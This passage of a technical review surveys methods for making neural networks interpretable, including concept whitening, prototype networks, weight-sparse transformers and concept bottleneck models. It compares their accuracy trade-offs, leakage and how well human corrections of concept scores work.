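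The networks with the filter loss were less accurate in all 12 single-category comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and more accurate in all eight multi-category ones. Zhang and colleagues suggested that clarifying the units early makes later learning easier. But the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. Two of the eight gains are hard to interpret because accuracy was measured over 30 separate yes-or-no decisions per image. Answering "no" every time would score 96.7%, and the ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73%.

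A later test by another group was much less favourable. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, trained the method with VGG-16 on the same six animals and got 72.4%, against 89.6% for a plain network with global average pooling. Training failed to converge on 200 bird species. They were testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but the loss is also a plausible cause of the failure. It requires each unit to stay inactive on all categories but one, which leaves VGG-16's 512 final units with fewer than three per species. It also penalises a beak detector that would be useful for many species. Restricting units to one category is a form of class selectivity, which lowered accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded it directly.

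### Turning the axes towards chosen concepts

Concept whitening starts from a list of concepts and a set of example pictures for each. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, used it to replace one of a network's batch normalisation layers. Batch normalisation rescales units but leaves them correlated with one another. Whitening also removes the correlations. For a vector of activations z, it computes

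ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with W<sup>T</sup>W = Σ<sup>−1</sup>,

where μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together.

For example, two units might each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. Their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.6, and their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.4. Dividing these results by √1.6 and √0.4 respectively gives uncorrelated values that each have variance 1. When plotted as points, the activations form an elliptical cloud before whitening and a round one afterwards.

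A round cloud stays round however it is turned, so whitening leaves the choice of axes open. The second step uses this freedom. It looks for a rotation Q, with columns q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and so on, that maximises

Σ<sub>j</sub> (average of q<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>ψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to Q<sup>T</sup>Q = I.

The module's output is Q<sup>T</sup>ψ(z). Its first entry should be high for examples of the first concept, its second for examples of the second, and so on. Any remaining entries have no assigned meaning, but later layers can still use them.

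Training alternates between the two aims. The network learns to classify for 20 batches of images with Q fixed, then adjusts Q on one batch of concept examples with everything else fixed. The concept examples can come from a different dataset than the classification images. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained networks to recognise 365 kinds of scene and took their concepts from objects cropped out of MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

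| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed, which fits the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues. But the whitened networks had one extra pass through the training images, which could hide a small drop in accuracy. Each network also had only three of its hundreds of axes aligned with concepts, so the result is weak evidence of how aligning all of them would affect accuracy.

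Concept whitening separated the concepts. Using seven concepts in ResNet-18, Chen, Bei and Rudin measured how similar the activations were for images of different concepts, and divided this by the similarity for images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. It was still 0.85 in a third network, which kept batch normalisation and added a loss that trained one axis to classify each concept. Units can therefore learn to tell concepts apart while the layer as a whole still represents those concepts in similar directions.

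### Phrases for units, and groups of units

Wickramanayake and colleagues took their concepts from written descriptions of the training images. Their network, CCNN, has an extra layer with one unit for each phrase, such as "orange beak" or "black crown". For the bird photographs, they chose 398 phrases distinctive of particular species. The classifier uses only the average of each unit's map, which makes CCNN close to a concept bottleneck model.

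One added loss trains each unit to predict whether its phrase appears in the image's description. If z is 1 when the phrase appears and 0 when it doesn't, and y is the unit's activation converted to a probability, the loss is −[z log y + (1 − z) log(1 − y)]. Another loss places the unit's map and the phrase in a shared vector space, where the map should be closer to its own phrase than to any other. A third compares the image with a counter-image that lacks the concept:

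max(0, s′ − s + 0.5),

where s is the similarity between the phrase and the unit's map for the image, and s′ is the same for the counter-image. If s is 0.6 and s′ is 0.4, the loss is 0.3, and it reaches zero only when s exceeds s′ by at least 0.5.

With VGG-16, accuracy on the 200 bird species was 73.3% with the classification loss alone, 77.2% with the phrase-prediction loss added, and 80.1% with all the losses. The gain probably comes from the descriptions, which contain information that the species labels don't. Each image had ten sentences of description, but accuracy was still 78.9% when Wickramanayake and colleagues used descriptions of only five images per species and reused them for similar images. The benefit was smaller for stronger networks. CCNN's lead over a plain network with global average pooling was 9.8 points with VGG-16 but only 1.5 with DenseNet-161 and 1.1 with ResNet-101.

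*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) forms concept groups without phrases or example pictures. The method divides each layer's units into groups before training and adds three terms to the loss. The first makes units in a group active in the same places. It measures the distance between two units with a softened version of 1 − IoU. If each unit is active at two positions and they share one, the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The second term makes each unit's activity cluster around one point. The third is a grouped penalty on weights, like the one in Object Bank's classifier.

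They then counted unique detectors with Network Dissection, adding up the counts for the layers they examined.

| Training images | Network | Unique detectors: ordinary | With groups | Accuracy: ordinary | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | AlexNet | 130 | 185 | 51.14% | 50.46% |
| Scenes | VGG-16 | 315 | 332 | 54.91% | 54.91% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 136 | 141 | 56.30% | 55.09% |
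| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 259 | 266 | 71.79% | 70.55% |

Only AlexNet trained on scenes gained many detectors. Most of them came from the penalty on weights, which alone raised the count to 173. On ImageNet, the networks gained five to seven detectors and lost about 1.2 points of accuracy. The method worked better on artificial images of coloured shapes, where a network had to decide only whether a square was present. The network's second layer detected 14 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and combinations, compared with 10 after ordinary training.

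### Prototypes: detectors for learned image patches

Some visual evidence is easier to show than to name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that learns ten *prototypes* for each class. Each prototype is a vector that the network compares with its activations at every position in the image. The prototype's score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance at the closest position and ε is a tiny constant. A closer match gives a higher score. A linear layer combines the scores to predict the class.

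Two added losses pull each training image towards a prototype of its own class and push it away from those of other classes. The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so a person can look at the patch. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for the head of that species scored 3.954, and the one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

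Chen, Li and colleagues described ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. In tests by Wickramanayake and colleagues, it was less accurate than the plain pooling network by half a point with VGG-16, 7.6 points with DenseNet-161 and 13.1 points with ResNet-101. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), later versions changed the shape of the prototypes. Gen-ProtoPNet uses larger rectangular patches, and XProtoNet lets the size and position of the region vary.

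These explanations work only if patches that are close in the network's vector space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that close patches can look different. They took test images in which a head prototype correctly matched a bird's head, and changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could not see the difference, and the network still chose the right species. But the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, often with a very high score.

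Their second experiment found a problem that could arise in ordinary use, without the deliberately crafted noise that can fool most networks. They heavily compressed the training images of half the species as JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. For a test image of a compressed species, prototypes that had matched the compressed version scored far lower on the clean original, although the two looked almost identical. The prototypes had evidently learned to respond partly to traces of compression, which a person looking at the patch would not suspect. Training on disturbed images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

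### When a unit responds to something else

The compression traces illustrate a problem with all these methods. An added loss tests a unit only on the training images, where many features occur together. Suppose that 95 of 100 birds with red legs also have a white patch, but only 5 of 900 other birds do. A unit that detects white patches perfectly then agrees with the label "red leg" on 990 of the 1,000 images, and only the other ten show that it has learned the wrong feature.

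Wickramanayake and colleagues found such a unit. When they trained CCNN without the losses that compare maps with phrases and counter-images, the unit for "red leg" responded to white patches, because most training images with red legs also had white patches. Counter-images help because some of them show a white patch without red legs. With all the losses, the units responded to the right part and matched their phrases in 84.1% of cases, up from 78.8% with phrase prediction alone. About one case in six was still wrong, even though the test used only the ten images that most activated each unit.

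The mistakes became easier to see on new classes. Wickramanayake and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a CCNN, originally trained on the six Pascal VOC animals, to recognise deer, rabbits, polar bears, otters and foxes. It reached 96% accuracy, although some of the concept scores it used had the wrong names, as with some classemes. "Wing" contributed to its recognition of foxes, "feathery tail" to deer, and "beak" to polar bears, whose muzzles can look like beaks from some angles.

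In concept whitening, a concept's axis responds to different features at different layers. At the second layer of ResNet-18, the images that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed". Chen, Bei and Rudin consider this a useful discovery about how networks build up a concept, but it also means that the alignment step can succeed at a layer that can't yet represent aeroplanes. At the 16th layer, the top images did show the right objects. A photograph of a sunset also rose in the "airplane" ranking at deeper layers, and Chen, Bei and Rudin suggested that the network might be using the sky to detect aeroplanes.

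They also trained a network on images of skin lesions with "age < 20" as a concept. A patient's age isn't visible in such an image, so the axis can only track visible features that tend to occur in young patients.

Another limit of whitening is that it makes all axes uncorrelated. Aeroplanes and sky often appear together, so perfect detectors for them would be correlated, and at least one of the two axes must be imperfect. The effect is small unless the concepts are closely linked. If two concepts have a correlation of r, each axis in the best balanced uncorrelated pair has a correlation of (√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))/2 with its concept, which is 0.97 when r is 0.5 and 0.89 when r is 0.8. Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed a looser version of whitening that allows correlations within groups of related concepts.

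### Sparse networks and concepts that nobody chose

Another approach is to restrict the network so that spreading a concept over many units is inefficient, then find out what the units detect. The main recent experiments use language models, so they show how the restriction affects units but not how much it would reduce accuracy in image recognition.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could therefore draw on only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many units.

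Researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other component was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

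The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One unit is positive for both types of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. Only some of these components had the same meaning throughout the training text. More complex tasks often involved components that also did other jobs.

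With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. This suggests that some of the loss in accuracy from making models interpretable comes from the models being too small. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both problems.

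A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. In another circuit, a component that responded to men's names in the full model responded to women's names once the rest of the model was removed. Drori attributed these problems to the search method rather than to sparse training. Drori's experiments switched components off completely instead of freezing them at their averages.

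Some of the original circuits have passed a stronger test. Gao and colleagues found one that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause the full model to make mistakes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, found where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rule counted only if it also held reliably on new text, which it did for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description that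 passes the test.

Limiting how many units are active at once may reduce accuracy less than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 units in each of its five main processing layers, but allowed only the eight most active units in a layer to respond at a time. (Sparse autoencoders apply a similar limit to a network that has already been trained.) A language model described each unit from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the unit would respond to other passages, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of units.

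The dense model that predicted equally well had 1,024 units per layer, so the clearer units required a layer eight times as wide. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that prediction error was roughly proportional to M<sup>−0.038</sup>K<sup>−0.015</sup>, where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of units allowed to respond. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same.

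## Networks that must predict labelled concepts first

In most of the methods in the previous section, later layers can bypass the named units. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by predicting a score for every concept on a list and passing only those scores to the final classifier. If the list covers what the task requires, the model can come close to an ordinary network in accuracy, and a person can correct its scores. An incomplete list lowers accuracy, and the usual ways of restoring it add information that people cannot interpret.

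### Earlier bottlenecks

Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, replaced each image with text. Their system wrote a caption, then asked and answered ten questions about the image. A classifier used only this text to predict which of 80 kinds of object were present. Its mean average precision was 56.0%, compared with 61.1% for a classifier that used a convolutional network's activations. It reached 72.2% with captions and answers written by people, so the main limitation was probably the quality of the generated text rather than the use of text itself. The text was also easy to edit. When the researchers changed "zebras" to "cows" in one image's answers and increased the number of animals by one, an image search returned different pictures.

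Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, put a bottleneck inside a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained linear detectors for 70 parts and materials, such as doors and metal, on the activations of one layer. They then froze the detectors and retrained the layers after them, which received 70 named channels instead of 1,024 unnamed ones. The network labelled 95.5% of pixels correctly, compared with 95.6% for the same network given equally long extra training but no bottleneck. The intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes, was 76.2% for both.

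Losch and colleagues checked whether the network used the concepts sensibly by setting all evidence for parts and materials of buildings to zero. The IoU for buildings fell from 91.4% to 0. With the bottleneck at a later layer, the IoU fell only to 25.5%, so the other concepts there must also have carried information about buildings.

### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a general method. A function g converts the image x into k concept scores, and a function f converts those scores into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Almost any network can be given this form by resizing a layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. The network needs concept labels c and a task label y for every training image, but not for new images.

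Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two functions only come together at test time. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's typical mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise, over all training images,

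L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>C,j</sub>(g<sub>j</sub>(x), c<sub>j</sub>).

The first term is the label error, and the sum is the total concept error. The constant λ sets how much the concept errors count. If the label error is 0.5 and the concept errors add up to 2, the total is 2.5 with λ = 1 and 0.52 with λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. A small λ lets the network distort its concept scores to predict the label better. This is one cause of leakage, in which the scores carry information about the label that the concept names do not express.

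### The bird and knee datasets

The standard test for these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from a single online worker with no special knowledge of birds, and workers often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown.

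Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. Because of the vote, all the training images of a species share one concept vector, even if a wing is hidden or the males and females look different, so the vector is in effect a code for the species.

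The other dataset has 36,369 observations of knees, each with an X-ray. The task is to predict the severity of osteoarthritis, graded from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone, which radiologists also use to decide the grade. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, unlike two birds of the same species.

### Accuracy compared with a standard network

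The table shows accuracy on birds and the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade, where lower is better. The network in the last row learned to predict the concepts as an extra task, but it did not have to predict the label from them.

| Model | Bird accuracy | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
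| Standard network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network, concepts as extra task | 83.8% | 0.425 |

On the bird task, the joint model is 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network, and the other two bottleneck models are more than 6 points less accurate. On the knee task, all three have a slightly lower error than the standard network, and the sequential model needs only about a quarter of the training data to match it.

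The last row is a better comparison, because that network also had the concept labels during training. The joint model scores 3.7 points lower than that network on birds, and its lead on knees shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Much of the apparent benefit on knees therefore seems to come from the additional labels, and a network without a bottleneck could get it too.

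The bottleneck models predicted the concepts well. On birds they got 3.1% to 3.4% of concept labels wrong, or three to four of the 112 per image, while linear probes on the standard network got 9.3% wrong. Low error rates are easy to achieve here because most concepts are absent from most birds. But the bottleneck models also had a higher F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reporting an absence, at 0.92 compared with 0.77 for the probes. Training a network to predict the particular concepts someone needs therefore works better than looking for them in a finished network.

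### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value and runs f again. For example, f could be a linear layer that distinguishes two cuckoo species by three concepts: yellow beak, black beak and white belly. Its weights, invented here, are (2, −2, 1) for the yellow-billed cuckoo and (−2, 2, 1) for the black-billed one.

| | Yellow beak | Black beak | White belly | Score, yellow-billed | Score, black-billed |
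|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Belly corrected | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Beak corrected | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −1.1 |

At first the model predicts the black-billed cuckoo and gives the yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 23%. Confirming that the belly is white raises both species' scores equally, so their probabilities don't change. Someone who sees that the beak is yellow can set both beak scores together, which raises the probability of the yellow-billed cuckoo to 98%.

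Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the labels in their datasets. On the knee dataset, they first ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped. Correcting two concepts then reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird dataset, they corrected whole groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, presumably because many corrections were as irrelevant as the white belly above.

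Correcting the concepts changed which model was most accurate. Independent training gave the lowest knee error once all ten concepts were correct, because its f had learned from true concepts. In the sequential and joint models, f had learned from predicted scores, whose typical values differ from those of the true concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee data with λ = 0.01, correcting its concepts slightly increased the error. For reasons they could not explain, replacing f with a linear layer also made corrections on the knee data less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar.

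In the bird models, f takes each concept's raw score before its conversion to a probability, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw score. Koh and colleagues therefore substituted the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Feeding probabilities to f instead made corrections work better, but lowered accuracy before any correction from 80.1% to 77.6%. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the need for the percentile substitution to the fact that a unit can contain more than its concept, in which case knowing the concept does not determine what value the unit should have.

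These gains are probably larger than real users would get. In the bird dataset, the "correct" concept values describe the species, not the individual photograph, so each one is a clue to the species, although Koh and colleagues withheld the values for parts that were not visible. In the knee dataset, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in patients who at some point met the standard X-ray threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee. The dataset records zeros for everyone else, so the concept labels partly depend on the grade they are supposed to predict.

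### When the list is incomplete

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a set of concepts incomplete when the concepts cannot fully explain the label. Even perfect detectors then leave the model guessing between some classes, like the two bird species in an earlier example that differed only in the beak. (The completeness error from the first section compares concepts with a model's output, not with the true label.)

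Losch and colleagues measured the effect by removing concepts from their list, starting with those that seemed least relevant to street scenes. For this test, they placed the bottleneck at the later of the two layers.

| Number of concepts | Mean IoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4% | 95.7% |
| 162 | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| 70 | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| 36 | 65.1% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 26.0% | 82.1% |

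Most of the 377 concepts were dispensable, but very short lists severely reduced accuracy. Losch and colleagues also tried lists of only concepts irrelevant to street scenes. These did worse when the lists were short, but the difference was negligible at 86 concepts. A long enough list can evidently support accurate predictions even if its concepts have little to do with the task.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a task with a known gap. They took eight yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class. The models received concept labels for only six of the eight. If the two missing attributes were independent coin flips, a model with six perfect concept scores would be right a quarter of the time. (Attributes of real faces are correlated, so the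 true limit is somewhat higher.)

A bottleneck model can also be inaccurate because its f is too simple, even when its list of concepts is sufficient. In one of their artificial tasks, the label was "yes" when exactly one of two concepts was present. The two concepts determine the label completely, but no weighted sum of them can express this rule, so a bottleneck model with a linear f scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing.

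### Adding unnamed units

The simplest repair is to give f some extra units with no assigned concept. Researchers call these units a side channel and the resulting model a hybrid. On the CelebA task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a hybrid reached 30.2% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for the plain bottleneck model and 26.8% for a network trained without concept labels. On CUB, a hybrid reached 77.2% with only 28 of the 112 concepts.

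Adding a few unnamed units to the labelled concepts may recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) kept all 112 bird concepts and added 16 unnamed units, which raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.7%. With 144 unnamed units, accuracy was 82.3%, almost the same as that of the standard network of Koh and colleagues. But their model also uses another small network to compute the weight of every concept separately for each image. This may account for part of the gain, and it means that a person can no longer read one fixed weight for "black wings" from the final layer.

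Unnamed units make corrections less reliable, as Koh and colleagues had warned. Suppose the cuckoo model has an extra unit that also responds to black beaks. Its activation is 1, and its weights are −3 for the yellow-billed cuckoo and 3 for the black-billed one. After someone corrects the beak, the yellow-billed cuckoo's score is 2.9 − 3 = −0.1 and the black-billed cuckoo's is −1.1 + 3 = 1.9. The model still chooses the black-billed cuckoo because the correction did not change the extra unit's activation. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, correcting concepts had little effect on the hybrids, which were less accurate than plain bottleneck models after several corrections.

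Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, add a training penalty that makes the model depend less on the side channel. The developer can then choose how much accuracy to give up for a more readable decision.

Another approach is to let corrections change the unnamed units too. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) learn how the named and unnamed scores vary together by treating them all as one multivariate normal distribution. When someone corrects a concept, the model moves each unnamed unit to its expected value given the correction. Suppose the extra unit in the cuckoo example usually falls by 2 when the yellow-beak score rises by 1. Correcting that score from 0.3 to 1 then lowers the unit from 1 to −0.4. The species scores become 4.1 and −2.3, and the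 model chooses the yellow-billed cuckoo. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models on several incomplete tasks and that corrections still work. A person can see how the unnamed units tend to change with the named ones, but still cannot tell what the unnamed units represent.

### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, have no separate unnamed units. Each concept gets a vector instead of a single number. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, c<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> for when the concept is present and c<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> for when it is absent. From the two together it estimates the probability p<sub>i</sub> that the concept is present. The final layer receives the mixture

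c<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> + (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)c<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>.

If c<sup>+</sup> is (4, 1), c<sup>−</sup> is (−1, 2) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (−0.5, 1.9). If a person sees that the concept is present, they can set p to 1, which changes the mixture to (4, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

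The table compares four models that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained with the same backbone on each task. "Arrows" is an artificial task in which the model must decide whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction. Its two concepts cover only which side of a fixed line each arrow is on.

| Model | CUB | CelebA | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 73.4% | 26.8% | 97.6% |
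| Plain bottleneck | 73.0% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Hybrid | 70.7% | 30.2% | 96.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% | 30.6% | 97.1% |

Concept embeddings recover all the accuracy lost on the incomplete tasks, and on CUB they are 3.7 points more accurate than the network without concept labels. That lead may come from the labels rather than the vectors, since the standard network of Koh and colleagues also improved when it was trained to predict concept labels as an extra task. That network, which had a different backbone, was also more accurate on CUB than any model in this table. The hybrid's low score on CUB is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 64.3% to 77.7%.

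In the arrow task, the recovered accuracy comes from information that the concept names don't describe. A predictor given only the two true concepts would be right at most 75% of the time, because two arrows on the same side of the line can still be more than 90 degrees apart. Concept embeddings reach 97.1%, so their vectors must also contain information about the arrows' exact directions.

On CUB, the model shows a person 112 probabilities, but its final layer receives 112 vectors of 16 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers. These vectors vary from image to image. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and a species had the weights (1, −1) for "white wings". An image with c<sup>+</sup> = (4, 1) would add 3 to the species' score, while one with c<sup>+</sup> = (1, 3) would subtract 2, even if the model gave "white wings" a probability of 1 in both cases. A person can see whether the model detected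 white wings, but not why they counted for or against the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors were grouped by species, which they regard as a richer representation of the concept. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such vectors may be less interpretable than single scores because they allow more leakage.

Correcting concept values helps concept embedding models more than it helps hybrids, but how much depends on the task. On CelebA, concept embeddings gained more from corrections than plain bottleneck models did. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found the opposite on CUB, which has a complete concept list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compared several models that let extra information through. Some stopped improving with corrections when CUB's concept list was incomplete,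 but improved again when it contained all 112 concepts. Concept embeddings trained without random corrections improved very little even with the full list. Models with extra capacity can therefore be hardest to correct when the list is incomplete, which is also when they are most useful for accuracy.

### Sparse groups of attributes

Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, kept one number per concept and changed the final classifier instead. In a linear layer, each concept always has the same effect, whatever else is in the picture. But a road may mean something different in a mountain landscape than in a city. Their model predicts how beautiful people find British landscapes, on a scale from 1 to 10, using 102 attributes and learned groups of those attributes. The activation of group i is

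z<sub>i</sub> = Π<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub><sup>G<sub>ij</sub></sup>,

where a<sub>j</sub> is the score of attribute j, and the weights G<sub>ij</sub> within a group are at least zero and add up to 1. This works like a soft "and". Suppose a group gives equal weight to "snow" and "rugged". If their scores are 0.81 and 0.64, the group's activation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the score for "rugged" falls to 0.01, the activation falls to 0.09, although an ordinary average would still be 0.41.

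The prediction starts from the average rating of 4.43 and adds or subtracts the contributions of a few groups. Only nine groups, involving 27 attributes, could change the rating by more than half a point, so a person can inspect nearly the whole final step. With at most five groups per image, the model's ranking of landscapes had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.609 with people's ratings, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary network. An earlier model with a linear final layer lost a similar amount of accuracy, so the groups made explanations much shorter but did not recover much accuracy.

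Marcos and colleagues also applied both models to 1.7 million photographs from Flickr and compared the resulting maps of Britain with people's average ratings for each area. The two models' correlations with those ratings differed by less than 0.01. The researchers suggest that some of the ordinary network's lead came from overfitting to its original dataset. But averaging over many photographs hides errors on individual ones, so the maps are weaker evidence of equal accuracy than a test on single images would be.

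The explanations can expose gaps in the list of attributes. The model rated one image of a rock face too highly because the rock looked rugged and climbable. It didn't account for the graffiti on the rock because it had no attribute for graffiti. The attribute scores are harder to check. The correlation was only 0.468 before the researchers trained the whole network on the beauty ratings, so the rise to 0.609 depended on changing the attribute detectors. The detectors remained almost as accurate on their original training dataset, but nobody had labelled those attributes in the British landscapes. The correlation may have risen because the detectors had adapted to a new kind of photograph, or because their scores had started to carry information about beauty under the old attribute names.

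## Concept layers named by language models

Concept bottleneck models need someone to label every training image for every concept. For the bird photographs in CUB, that took about 3.7 million labels. For ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, a list of 4,500 concepts would take almost six billion. Around 2022, researchers began to avoid this work by having a language model write the list and a vision-language model such as CLIP score the images. The resulting models can come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of a linear probe on the same backbone. But some are almost as accurate when random words replace the concepts, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the concept names are meaningful.

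### From a class name to a prediction

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues built the first bottleneck model for ImageNet in this way, using a five-step method.

1. Ask GPT-3, an early large language model, for each class's most important features, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, nearly repeat another phrase, get low CLIP scores on all the training images, or come too close to a class name. (Explaining that an image shows a cat because it shows a cat would be useless.)
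3. Have CLIP score every training image against every phrase. The score is the product of the image's vector and the phrase's vector.
4. Fit a table of weights, W<sub>c</sub>, that turns the backbone's vector f(x) into one score per phrase. Training makes each phrase's scores rise and fall with CLIP's scores for it.
5. Train a linear layer, W<sub>f</sub>, to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

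In the fourth step, the researchers standardise and cube both sets of scores before comparing them. An image two standard deviations above average then counts eight times as much as an image one standard deviation above, so the fit depends mostly on images that clearly match the phrase. The researchers drop any phrase whose scores still match poorly on held-out images. The final ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, and each class uses about 30 of them.

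People can correct this model like any other bottleneck model. It mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, which is a kind of hat, and setting the score for "a hat" to zero fixed the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues also changed ten weights in the final layer by hand, which corrected the model's predictions on 38 validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong.

### What the main methods use at each step

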